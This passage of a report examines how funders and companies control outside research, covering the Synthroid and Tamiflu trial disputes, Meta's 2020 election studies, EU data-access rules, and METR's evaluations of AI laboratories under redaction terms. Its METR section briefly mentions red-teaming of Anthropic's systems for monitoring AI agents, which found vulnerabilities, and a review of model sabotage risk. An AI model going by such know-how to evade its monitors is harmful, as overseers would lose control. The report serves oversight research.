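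A trial can pass all those checks and still favour the sponsor. The company might compare its drug with too low a dose of a rival, for example, or choose an outcome on which the drug is likely to look good. The authors can also interpret mediocre results generously. Cochrane has some direct evidence of this, having found that conclusions agreed with results less often in company-sponsored studies than in others (risk ratio 0.83, from six papers).

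A more innocent possibility is that companies pay for large trials mainly when they already have good reason to expect success. Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors at random in Gujarat, but nobody assigned the trial sponsors that way, so the comparison can't rule this out. It also can't isolate the effect of the money, because a company that sponsors a trial usually controls the design and the data as well, and the 1.27 measures the combined effect.

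The most-cited trials offer weak evidence that a company's involvement matters beyond its funding. All 409 received company money, and the results favoured the sponsor in 92% of those with an industry-affiliated author, compared with 79% of those without one. However, the share was also higher where industry paid the whole cost (92%) than where it paid only part (80%), and trials with industry authors were probably often fully funded by industry. The most-cited trials are also an unusual sample, since drugs that work tend to attract more citations than drugs that don't.

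### Who may publish

Contracts and protocols show control more clearly, because they state what the company may do. Gøtzsche and colleagues (2006) read 88 protocols that two Danish ethics committees had approved, 44 in 1994 and 1995 and 44 in 2004. According to Kasenda and colleagues' summary, sponsors could have prevented publication in half of the trials. *Are investigators’ access to trial data and rights to publish restricted*, a later Danish study, reports that 41 of the 44 protocols from 2004 (93%) constrained publication when milder restrictions are included. It found similar restrictions in more recent trials, and no case in which anyone had told the patients about them.

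Kasenda and colleagues used a larger sample of 647 protocols with some company involvement. Six ethics committees in Switzerland, Germany and Canada had approved the protocols between 2000 and 2003. An agreement about publication was mentioned in 456 of them, and in 393 of those (86%) the company could block a paper or at least review it before publication.

The 86% figure combines the right to block publication with the right to review a paper beforehand, because the wording was often too ambiguous for Kasenda and colleagues to separate them. The two rights are very different in practice. The University of California, for instance, gave sponsors 30 days to comment on a paper, and 60 more if they needed to file a patent, but did not let them block publication.

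The same data show that a company can support a trial without controlling it. In a minority of the trials, academics were the formal sponsor, responsible for running the trial, while the company supplied drugs, logistical help or part of the money.

| What the protocol let the company do | Company was the sponsor (417 protocols) | Academics were the sponsor, with company support (39 protocols) |
|---|---|---|
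| Block papers, or at least review them | 92% | 26% |
| Nothing that constrained publication | 3% | 64% |
| Terms in a separate document | 5% | 10% |

Thirty-nine protocols is a small group, and academics who run their own trials presumably need the company's money less. Still, most of these academics took something of value from a company and kept the right to publish.

Readers of the published papers could rarely tell which arrangement applied. Kasenda and colleagues found journal papers for 268 of the trials whose agreements they could read, and 197 of those papers did not mention the agreement. Another 25 suggested that the authors had been free to publish, but the protocols for 18 of those trials restricted publication. What authors disclose is therefore a poor guide to a sponsor's powers, at least for trials of that period.

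### Betty Dong and the thyroid drug

In 1987 Flint Laboratories wanted proof that Synthroid, its synthetic thyroid hormone, was better than cheaper versions. Synthroid dominated a market worth $600 million a year. Flint approached Betty Dong, a pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), who had already written favourably about the brand. Rennie (1997) describes what followed in *Thyroid Storm*, an editorial in the medical journal JAMA.

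Dong signed a contract in 1988 under which the data were "not to be published or otherwise released without written consent" from the company. She assumed the clause was routine. University rules forbade it, but at the time nobody at UCSF had to check such contracts centrally.

Each patient took Synthroid and three competing products in random order, for at least six weeks each. Boots Pharmaceuticals, which had taken over Flint, inspected the work about three times a year and raised only small problems. At the end of 1990 Dong sent Boots the results, which showed the four products were equivalent. Her team later calculated that patients could save $356 million a year by switching.

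Boots spent the next four years attacking the study. It listed scores of supposed flaws, including failures to take steps the protocol had never required, and complained to the university's chancellor. Two university investigations found only minor problems. Dong submitted the paper to JAMA in April 1994, and after five reviewers had examined it, the journal planned to publish it on 25 January 1995. Dong withdrew it twelve days before that date, after a new university lawyer read the clause and told her that UCSF would not defend the authors if Boots sued.

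The company did not face the same restriction on using Dong's data. That summer its employees published their own analysis of her results without crediting her team, and reached the opposite conclusion, that the products were not equivalent. The article appeared in a journal where one of the employees was an associate editor.

The company stopped blocking the original paper only after press coverage and action by a regulator. The *Wall Street Journal* reported the story in April 1996. In November the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that the company, renamed Knoll after the chemical group BASF bought it, had broken the law in promoting Synthroid. Knoll had relied on a 48-hour study of healthy volunteers even though it had Dong's much more suitable study, which it had not disclosed. Later that month Knoll agreed not to block the paper, though it still maintained that the data did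 not support the conclusions.

JAMA published the paper unchanged in April 1997. The delay may have cost American consumers more than $2 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Drug Firm Suppressed Test Data for Years, Doctors Say* (1997). Synthroid users brought a class action, and The Nation reported that the company offered nearly $100 million to settle it.

By the time of the dispute, Dong had finished the study and had the results, so she no longer needed Boots' money or data. But a clause from seven years earlier still required the company's signature before she could publish. A company can therefore keep control over publication after both kinds of dependence have ended, although it usually gets that control while the researcher still wants the contract. A laboratory's right to redact an AI evaluation is narrower than this veto, but the evaluator similarly agrees to it before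 knowing the results.

Financial dependence did matter at the university. Rennie suspected that some of Dong's colleagues kept quiet because they feared sponsors would move to friendlier universities or commercial testing firms. UCSF worried about having to pay damages, and the sale of Boots had raised the amount at stake. It could have asked a court whether the clause was reasonable, given that Boots knew it was hiring a university with a duty to publish. UCSF's first lawyer had thought the clause unlikely to cause trouble.

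### Tamiflu and the missing reports

Roche, which makes Tamiflu, did not fund the Cochrane review of the drug and could not veto it, but the company had the clinical study reports.

Governments bought Tamiflu in bulk as protection against a flu pandemic. The United States alone had stockpiled nearly $1.5 billion worth before the 2009 outbreak. Health agencies expected the drug to prevent complications such as pneumonia and keep people out of hospital. *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports* (Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar, 2012) found that most claims about these benefits, and perhaps all, went back to a single 2003 analysis of ten trials that Roche had run. Only two of the ten had appeared in peer-reviewed journals, according to *Reporting bias in medical research*.

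Cochrane's 2006 review had relied on that analysis. The reviewers took Roche's summary largely on trust and later said that their evidence on complications might be unreliable. Independent funding had not prevented this, because they had only the company's account of most of the trials.

When the reviewers began an update in 2009, they asked Roche for the data. Doshi and colleagues, who were among them, published a dated record of the replies:

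- In October 2009 Roche declined because it had already given another group access, and a second analysis might conflict with that group's work.
- Roche then offered a confidentiality agreement. The reviewers would have had to keep the data secret, and also the existence of the agreement, so they refused to sign.
- In December, after the reviewers had raised their doubts in the medical journal *BMJ*, Roche publicly promised full reports on the ten trials "within the coming days".
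- In 2010 it supplied about 3,200 pages, which turned out to be only parts of the reports. That August it questioned the reviewers' independence and complained that they were copying journalists into their emails.
- In January and April 2011 it told them that they already had all the detail they needed, and that weighing a drug's benefits and risks was a job for regulators.

Roche also provided no reports on the other Tamiflu trials that the reviewers had identified. Some of its concerns, such as patient confidentiality, were legitimate, but it never explained why removing names wouldn't address them.

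The reviewers got further with the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which sent them tens of thousands of pages in 2011 under freedom of information rules. But the EMA itself lacked full reports for at least 15 Tamiflu trials, apparently because it had never asked Roche for them, even though it had a legal right to see them.

Even the partial reports contained much that the journal papers had left out, including serious adverse events in some trials. They also described what was in the placebos and how researchers had decided whether to count pneumonia as a complication of flu or as an adverse event. Without the reports, the reviewers could not have known how many trials there were.

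Pulse reported in *Gold standard review casts further doubt on benefit of antivirals for flu* that by 2014 the reviewers had 107 clinical study reports on Tamiflu and a similar drug, Relenza, from the EMA and the two manufacturers. *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children* (Jefferson, Jones and colleagues, 2014) used those reports and regulators' comments instead of journal papers, which no Cochrane review had done before. The review's formal analysis of Tamiflu covered 20 trials and 9,623 people, according to Pulse.

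They found that Tamiflu shortened symptoms by about half a day, but found no good evidence that it reduced complications or hospital admissions, the two benefits that had justified much of the stockpiling. It made nausea and vomiting more likely, and people who took it to prevent flu had more headaches, psychiatric disturbances and kidney problems, according to Medical Xpress' *Tamiflu and Relenza* (2014). MDedge reported in *Convincing evidence of benefit lacking despite stockpiling* that the reviewers questioned whether governments should stockpile the drug.

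The FDA had reached a similar view of complications long before. It knew of the same ten trials when it approved Tamiflu in 1999, concluded that they did not show a reduction in complications, and made Roche say so on the label. But it never publicly challenged the other American health agencies that claimed more for the drug. The FDA's correct conclusion was available from the start, but the people buying the stockpiles mostly relied on the published analysis.

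Roche called the 2014 review's analysis flawed, and the EMA stood by its own assessment. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to Cochrane Review on Tamiflu and Relenza*, Peter Openshaw of Imperial College London objected that most of the trials involved healthy adults with seasonal flu and so may reveal little about a pandemic. *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* criticizes the reviewers for counting everyone who had received the drug, including people who turned out not to have flu, whom an antiviral could hardly help. A later analysis with Roche funding found a benefit of about a day in people with laboratory-confirmed flu, and none in the rest.

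These objections are reasonable, and access to the reports did not settle them. But it let people outside Roche and the regulators properly debate how to analyse the trials, which they could not do in 2009. A bigger grant would not have got the reviewers the reports any sooner, because no one but Roche could have sold them.

### What the new rules repaired

Companies still pay for their own trials. The main reforms since the Dong case have instead reduced their control over what outsiders can learn.

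Registration requires a sponsor to list a trial publicly at the start, so that the sponsor can't hide it if the results disappoint. In the United States, a 2007 Act and a 2016 rule require sponsors of the trials they cover to register them within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. Sponsors must then post summary results within 12 months of the trial's main completion date, according to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*. The law exempts phase 1 trials, the earliest tests in people, and small feasibility studies of devices, according to *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results*. A European Union law in force since 2022 also requires sponsors to post results, normally within a year.

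Under rules like these, the Tamiflu reviewers could have counted the trials from the start. The rules would also have weakened Boots' veto if they had covered Dong's study. The duty to report usually falls on the sponsor, so Boots would have had to post the results it was trying to suppress.

A posted summary contains much less information than a full report, though. *Access to regulatory data from the European Medicines Agency* describes a comparison of how fully different types of document reported the methods and outcomes that a reviewer needs. Clinical study reports gave complete information on 90% of the items, registry entries on 51% and journal papers on 46%. Even if Roche had posted summaries of all its trials, the reviewers would probably still have needed the full reports.

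The EMA's release of data goes further. In 2010 the agency announced plans to publish clinical study reports after deciding on a drug, and it now publishes clinical data from companies' marketing applications, according to its *Joint response from European Medicines Regulatory Network* (2026). Reviewers no longer depend on the manufacturer's goodwill for the documents the EMA releases. But the EMA can publish only what it has received, and the 15 incomplete Tamiflu reports show that it may not receive everything.

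These reforms don't cover the choices a company makes before the trial starts, such as what to compare its drug with, so some of the bias that Cochrane found could remain even if reporting were perfect. Cochrane's search for papers ended in 2015, before several of the reforms took effect, so its figures can't be used to measure how much the reforms have helped.

### Compliance in 2026

The FDA (2026) still found no results on the public registry for 29.6% of the trials that very probably had to report them. On 30 March it sent reminders asking for voluntary compliance to more than 2,200 companies and researchers responsible for over 3,000 trials. TranspariMED (2026), which campaigns for fuller reporting, says the FDA had never before contacted most of the institutions about this duty. In October the FDA sent formal noncompliance letters to two companies, Duchesnay and Addex (Russo, 2026,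 *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

For two thirds of the UK studies that finished in 2023, no one had published the results or reported their publication to the Health Research Authority, according to the authority's *New research transparency data on UK clinical trials published* (2026).

The European figures vary by source. In May, Bruckner's *Half of clinical trials of medicines in Europe violate new transparency law* described a study of the first 234 trials due to report under the 2022 law. Sponsors had reported 116 on time and 20 late, and had published no substantive results for the other 98. Universities as well as companies run these trials, so commercial secrecy can't explain all of the missing results.

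After pressure from health groups, the EMA began emailing reminders to sponsors and publishing the reporting rate every quarter. In its latest count, results were missing for less than 10% of the trials that are due, according to Bruckner (2026), in *European Medicines Agency takes multiple steps to improve clinical trial reporting*. Some of the improvement is probably real, but regulators do not appear to check what the uploaded files contain, so a sponsor that uploads a nearly empty file may well count as having reported. The May study had found 47 supposed results documents that left out main outcomes, the number of participants or both.

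## The 2020 Facebook and Instagram election study, unpaid but by permission

The researchers who questioned Tamiflu took no money from Roche and had to fight for its data. In 2020 Facebook (now Meta) invited a group of academics to run experiments on the feeds of consenting users during the US presidential election, and did not pay them. The project is probably the closest precedent for an AI evaluator that works inside a laboratory without payment. Outsiders know unusually well how it went because an observer sat in on many of the meetings.

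### Who controlled what

Talia Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the outside team and chose 15 other academics. Both already chaired committees at Social Science One, a body that helps researchers get data from companies. Facebook (2020) promised not to pay the academics or veto their findings. Tucker told Fortune (2020) that taking no money from the company "was crucial to our independence".

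A later paper from the project, by Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, sets out who did the work and who paid for it. Together with Facebook's original terms, it gives this division:

| | Meta | Outside academics |
|---|---|---|
| **Money** | Paid the participants and the costs of recruitment and data collection | Took no pay, and got research assistants and time off teaching from foundations and universities |
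| **Data** | Held the platform data and wrote the code that prepared it | Reviewed and approved that code |
| **Analysis** | Helped design the studies and analyse the results | Had the final say on the analysis plan |
| **Publication** | Could review papers and remove confidential or personal information | Had the final say on the text |

The two sides also preregistered each study, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses before they had the data, so neither could quietly drop an unwelcome result.

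If Meta had withdrawn, the academics would still have received their salaries, but they could not have continued the study. A foundation could have paid the participants, but it could not have changed what they saw on Facebook.

Refusing Meta's money also reduced the academics' access. Researchers who work with social media companies often become temporary employees, which lets them handle the raw data. These academics turned that down, so they never had individual users' data on their own computers. They checked code and watched over a shared screen as Meta's researchers ran it.

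### Two of the experiments

The first four papers appeared in July 2023. One of them, *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), describes an experiment in which some users got a feed that showed the newest posts first. Those users spent much less time on Facebook and Instagram. On Facebook, the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two thirds and uncivil content fell by almost half, according to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023). Over three months, the chronological feed had no significant effect on polarisation or political knowledge.

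*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people become more extreme by hearing mostly from their own side. The researchers randomly divided 23,377 Facebook users into two groups. For one group, from 24 September to 23 December 2020, Facebook ranked posts lower if they came from friends, pages or groups that shared the user's politics. Such posts fell to 36.2% of what these users saw, compared with 53.7% in the control group. The researchers found no measurable change in any of eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party and belief in false claims. They could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more.

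These are careful results about a narrow question. The experiments lasted three months during a bitter campaign and could not undo the effects of years of earlier Facebook use. The participants were volunteers, and in another of the project's experiments only 1.3% of the people who saw the invitation agreed to take part. For ethical reasons, Nyhan and colleagues reduced like-minded content instead of increasing it, so their results don't rule out harm from increasing it.

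Meta interpreted the papers more broadly. In *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media*, its president of global affairs, Clegg (2023), said they added to research that found little evidence that the platforms' key features alone cause harmful polarisation. The journal *Science* objected to that interpretation. Stroud and Tucker, who controlled the text of the papers, had already persuaded Meta not to release the statement before the papers came out, but they had no control over the company's publicity.

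### Independence by permission

Facebook had invited Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, to observe the project and comment on it publicly. He attended about 350 online meetings and held 41 interviews with Meta's researchers and members of the outside team. In a commentary in *Science*, he judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy but said the project should not be a model for later ones. He wrote, "Independence by permission is not independent at all" (quoted in Times Higher Education, *Is Facebook election project a model for research on big tech?*, 2023).

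He explained why in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. Meta could refuse a request on privacy or legal grounds, and it also limited what the academics could test. They could switch off the algorithm or pay people to leave Facebook for a while, but when some of them wanted to invent new features and see whether these made users less polarised or better informed, Meta did not agree. Meta was also wary of letting them study closely what people wrote in their posts.

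Meta's researchers also influenced the order of the papers. They told Wagner that they expected the feed experiments to show the smallest effects, and they recommended finishing those first. This was practical, since the experiments were the easiest to analyse, and the academics agreed. But as a result, the first headlines were mostly about how little Facebook's algorithm had changed people's minds. The team could instead have started with its broad survey of how information moves around Facebook, though that was a much bigger job.

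In the most worrying example, one paper's lead authors asked Meta for data on who follows whom, and Meta said no. After *Science* had accepted the paper, one of the academics said it would have been nice to have the network data. A Meta researcher replied that they could have done that, and explained that another team in the same project was using a different kind of network data.

Wagner could not tell whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding. Former Meta employees had told him that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. If so, honesty on both sides couldn't solve the problem, because the academics could ask precise questions only about data they knew existed. Preregistration doesn't help either, because researchers can't plan to analyse data they have never heard of.

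AI evaluators could have the same difficulty with scope limitations. A company auditor has to disclose that important evidence was missing, but only if the auditor notices that it was. An evaluator that lists everything a laboratory refused to show it will still leave out whatever it didn't know to request.

### The academics' reply

Tucker drew a different lesson, calling the project a "huge illustration" of the value of giving outsiders platform data. Wagner agrees that the academics could not have written these papers without Meta.

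The argument resumed in 2025, when an article in *PNAS* described research of this kind as letting industry partners control how variables are coded. In *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, two of the project's academics, González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), accepted that companies have too much power over data. But they strongly disagreed with that description of their work, and with the suggestion that it was part of an effort by platforms to escape blame. In their *Reply to González-Bailón et al*, the critics argued that findings are hard to replicate when they rely on a platform's own classifiers and categories.

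Nyhan and colleagues decided how to use Facebook's estimates of users' politics and compared them with what users said about themselves, but Facebook built the classifier that produced them. Other academics can apply to the University of Michigan for data from the project, with names removed. This lets them recheck the analysis but not the raw records behind it.

A company can also mislead researchers by accident. In an earlier project with Social Science One, Facebook left out US users with no detectable political affiliation, almost half of the total. At least 110 researchers had already received the data, according to *Identifying and addressing data asymmetries so as to enable (better) science*.

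### The emergency changes to the algorithm

In 2024 critics challenged the chronological-feed experiment because Meta had changed Facebook's algorithm while the experiment was running. Around the start of November 2020, Meta introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" changes meant to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible after the election. The control group used the algorithmic feed, so the changes altered the baseline for the comparison, but Guess and colleagues did not report them in their paper.

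*Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) estimated the effect of the temporary changes from a different Meta dataset, which counted views of news links. Bagchi and colleagues used an outside organisation's ratings to sort more than a thousand news sources into trustworthy and untrustworthy. Between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021, untrustworthy sources' share of news views was about 24% lower than in the months before and after. Guess and colleagues had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, and Bagchi and colleagues argued that the temporary changes could explain a considerable part of that gap.

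The two teams defined untrustworthy content differently, so combining their figures gives only a rough estimate. If the emergency changes cut the share of untrustworthy content by 24% for the last 51 of the experiment's 91 days, then without them the algorithmic feed would have had about 32% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, instead of 41%. The original finding would then be too large but in the right direction. A surge of false claims after the election could have hidden some of the changes' effect, in which case the correction should be bigger.

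The effect of the changes on the findings about attitudes is less clear. If the changes also removed divisive posts, the control group may have been calmer than usual, and the experiment could have missed some harm from the normal algorithm. Nobody has measured whether this happened.

The original authors replied that they had compared the chronological feed with the algorithm in use at the time, and that readers shouldn't extend the results to other periods. Their paper had warned that a different ranking system might give different results, and they stood by its overall conclusions. Meta told Holden Thorp, the editor of *Science*, that it had been forthcoming about the measures. Wagner told Thorp that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them much, according to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing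 election misinformation*.

These accounts are compatible. A company can announce emergency measures without telling its partners when each one starts and how it affects the control group. As of 2024, the public still did not know these details for most of the 63 changes. Preregistration committed the researchers to a plan but did not stop Meta from changing the platform. Bagchi and colleagues point out that a company could make such changes to look better while researchers are studying it, though they don't show that Meta did so in 2020. AI evaluators have a similar reason to ask for a record of every change to a model and its safeguards during a test.

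The critics took no money from Meta either, and Meta did not review their paper. But they could check the experiment only because Meta had shared the dataset of news links. By 2024, Meta had not updated that dataset for two years.

In July 2026 the project published another experiment, with similar problems. For three months around the election, Meta had removed posts by repeat sources of falsehoods from the feeds of half the nearly 16,000 users in the study. Exposure to those sources fell by about 70%, but none of the ten outcomes measured on each platform changed, according to UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026). The study counted a source as untrustworthy only if Meta's fact-checking partners had caught it at least twice, so sources they missed counted as trustworthy. Meta has since ended the fact-checking programme in the United States,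 and nobody can repeat the experiment there.

Heiss and Freiling (2026) argue in *Addressing social media platforms' influence on academic research* that this kind of dependence is unique to social media, because scientists can test food and drugs for themselves. The Tamiflu case suggests that the contrast is less sharp, since only Roche had full reports of its trials. Still, other researchers could have run a new trial of Tamiflu, whereas they need Meta's cooperation to run a new experiment on Facebook's ranking system from inside. According to Free Press, Meta told *WIRED* that it had no plans to allow similar research in 2024.

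### Researchers without permission

New York University's Ad Observatory collected political adverts from Facebook without Meta's cooperation. Volunteers installed a browser extension that copied the adverts they saw and sent them to the researchers. In 2021 Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts, including that of the computer scientist Laura Edelson. The Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure later interviewed her about the election study in *The Facebook Studies series on Reimagining the Internet* (2023). *The Social Media Industry as a Commercial Determinant of Health* notes that Meta does not allow automated collection outside its own tools. AI companies can likewise ban the accounts of researchers who test their public models.

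Other researchers relied on CrowdTangle, a Meta tool for tracking how public posts spread. A former manager of the tool left Meta, complaining that the company "doesn't want to make the data available" to people who could hold it accountable. Meta closed CrowdTangle in 2024, and everyone lost the tool at once, whatever they had published. In the illustration at the start of the report, by contrast, a company withdraws access because it dislikes a finding.

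Meta now offers the Content Library, which also covers public posts but requires an application. *Decriminalizing same-sex relationships and its impact on social media discussions in Asia* used the library but does not come with the Facebook and Instagram data, so readers who want to check the results need Meta's permission too.

### Article 40 and the right to data

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act is meant to replace the company's permission with a regulator's. It covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million users in the EU, while the EU's powers over AI models come from a separate law. A researcher who wants internal data for a study of "systemic risks", such as the spread of harmful misinformation, goes through these steps:

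1. The researcher applies to a national regulator, either at home or in the country where the platform is based. For many of the largest platforms, that is Ireland.
2. The regulator in the platform's country decides whether the applicant qualifies as a "vetted researcher" and whether the project needs the data.
3. If so, it sends the platform a formal request for the data.
4. The platform can ask for changes if it doesn't have the data, or if sharing them would endanger security or trade secrets. The regulator decides whether to agree.

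The law makes financial independence a condition of access by requiring researchers to be independent of commercial interests and to disclose their funding. According to Mondaq, the Irish regulator can end access if a researcher stops meeting the conditions. The law gives researchers a right only to data, so it would not have entitled the 2020 team to change anyone's feed.

A separate clause lets researchers apply directly to the platforms for data that is already public. Heiss and Freiling report early findings that many platforms interpreted the eligibility rules too narrowly, or rejected or delayed applications without a clear reason.

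The route to internal data opened in October 2025, and one team applied for data from TikTok on the first day. Two of the team's members had taken part in a pilot on how to make the system work. The Irish regulator rejected the application on 19 February 2026 because it failed five of seven requirements, as the team recounts in DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026). Among other things, the team had not proved its status as vetted researchers or said enough about its independence from commercial interests.

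By May 2026 researchers had filed almost 50 requests but had not yet received any data, according to Brandstätter's *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (2026). A European Commission official said the process was improving as guidance developed. On 19 May the Commission and several national regulators met the platforms to help launch the first requests, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026).

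## METR, which takes no company money but works inside the companies

METR is in much the same position with the AI laboratories as the academics on Facebook's election study, who turned down Meta's pay but still needed its permission at every step. Much of what outsiders know about METR's terms with the companies comes from METR itself, which usually states at the top of a report what the company was allowed to change.

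### Donations and free tokens

METR is funded mainly by donations. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on technical methods, and the UK's AI Security Institute is among its funders. METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, and it can't take donations from employees of frontier companies or donations made at their direction. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

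METR accepts tokens, the units of model usage that laboratories normally sell. It describes the amount as significant and uses the tokens for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. SE Gyges objects that tokens are the laboratories' main product, so an evaluator that takes millions of dollars' worth of them is not financially independent. But METR's donors could presumably pay for its usage of public models instead, so its financial dependence is modest. Any work that uses unreleased models or internal records depends entirely on the laboratories granting access.

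### How the terms changed

METR began as the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, a research nonprofit, and became a separate organisation in late 2023. The team did its early work on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude under non-disclosure agreements. METR later explained on LessWrong that it had no right to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and that nobody formally expected its findings to affect a release. The team tested early versions of GPT-4 but not the one that OpenAI released, and could not fine-tune any of them. METR asked people not to say that it had "audited" either model.

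Later agreements let METR publish, although companies had to approve some of its reports first. For example, METR cut a few passages from its 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5, including some longer extracts from the model's reasoning. Sato, a METR staff member, listed the cuts on LessWrong and said that none had affected the conclusions.

In October 2025 METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR read the unredacted draft and asked for more evidence, which Anthropic supplied in writing and in conversation. Both organisations revised their documents several times. METR agreed with Anthropic about the risk and thought that, on balance, Anthropic had good reasons for its redactions. This gave readers of the public version an opinion on the redactions from a reviewer that had seen the full text.

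In early 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. An Anthropic employee had suggested the project.

METR has worked under at least five different sets of terms:

| Work | What METR could see | What the company could do | What METR could tell readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early pilots on GPT-4 and Claude | For GPT-4, early versions without fine-tuning | Keep all the findings secret | Nothing without permission |
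| *Frontier Risk Report*, May 2026 | Four companies' best internal models, with raw chains of thought and non-public information | Redact its own non-public information, or leave silently | Which redactions METR thought highly relevant |
| Summaries on Claude Mythos 5.1 and 5.2, September and November 2026 | The model, through remote access, plus answers to a questionnaire and an interview | Review and edit METR's draft | That Anthropic could edit, and that METR had approved the final text |
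| Review of Anthropic's claims about misalignment, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report | Veto the review or redact any part | That Anthropic had redacted nothing |
| Assessment of AI research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Internal data and staff, over 11 weeks | Redact non-public information | Whether Anthropic had redacted anything, and whether the findings depended on it |

The terms have not improved steadily. When METR (2026) summarised its tests of Mythos 5.1 in September, Anthropic gave it scores on 212 benchmarks and ten business days with the model, and could then edit the text. Anthropic could also edit the summary on Mythos 5.2 that METR (2026) published on 9 November, four days after the assessment from inside the company. METR had drawn up the observations in that summary in September, and it referred readers to the newer assessment for its fuller view. Still, between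 20 October and 9 November METR published some work that Anthropic could have vetoed, some that it could redact and some that it could edit. Readers can find out how much control a company had over a METR document from the note at the top, but not from METR's name alone.

### The four-company pilot

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot that led to the *Frontier Risk Report*. METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which parts of their non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. The companies could not veto the public report, but METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy and made minor edits in response to their comments.

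However, a company could withdraw at any time before it approved the release of its information, and METR had agreed in advance not to disclose the withdrawal. The published report names four participants, but readers cannot know whether a fifth started and dropped out. By contrast, when a company's auditor resigns over a scope limitation, the resignation is at least visible.

The companies could also remove or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it admitted that this judgment was subjective. Some interesting details that supported its main claims were removed without any note.

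METR said it had agreed to this because its work relies on good relationships with companies. It acknowledged that this reliance had influenced both the design of the pilot, including the silent exit, and smaller decisions. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to the assessment, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It also wrote, "We stand by our claims and conclusions even in light of these considerations."

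In the illustration at the start of this report, an evaluator withholds any finding worth less than the fees and access it expects to lose. METR earns no fees from the companies, but its account fits the access half of that formula quite well, because the claims it dropped had little value. Dropping weak claims is also good editing, though, and an evaluator with a legal right of entry might have cut the same sentences. When a cut both improves the text and helps keep good relations with a company, it is hard for anyone, perhaps including METR, to know which reason decided it.

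The missing comparisons are probably a greater loss than the weak claims, because a laboratory ranked worst of four would have had a strong reason to improve.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up AI development. If models help to build their successors, each generation could arrive sooner, leaving less time to check it.

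METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the team at the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, or roughly half a year of one person's work in total. The team held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free tokens, which METR used mainly to analyse the data.

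METR's team had done most of this work before 15 October, when Anthropic announced that METR would have employee-like access. Even so, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave the team more access than it had expected, although the company could refuse individual requests. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and learned when models had become available to most of Anthropic's staff. It did not ask to try the unreleased models for this assessment.

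Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were very uncertain, and said that a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

The benchmark evidence came from an index that Anthropic uses to combine many test scores into one. After October 2025 the index rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. It guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

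Data on unreleased models made it much harder to argue that progress had jumped once, with the Mythos models, and otherwise continued at its old pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could still make that argument. The newest of the internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

Access to the private version of Anthropic's August risk report also let METR make a criticism that nobody could have made from the public version alone. The public version put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. The private version was less definite, according to Brinsa. Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators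 and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

### The missing evidence

Under its agreement with Anthropic, METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and noted that some redactions were hard to describe clearly without revealing the redacted information.

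Readers of the public report can follow METR's benchmark analysis and see how much the answer depends on the assumptions. But Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for believing that AI is behind most of the acceleration. Ajeya Cotra works at METR, but she had no part in this project and saw only the public version. Anthropic also redacted METR's analysis of various bottlenecks that might slow progress, as Mowshowitz notes.

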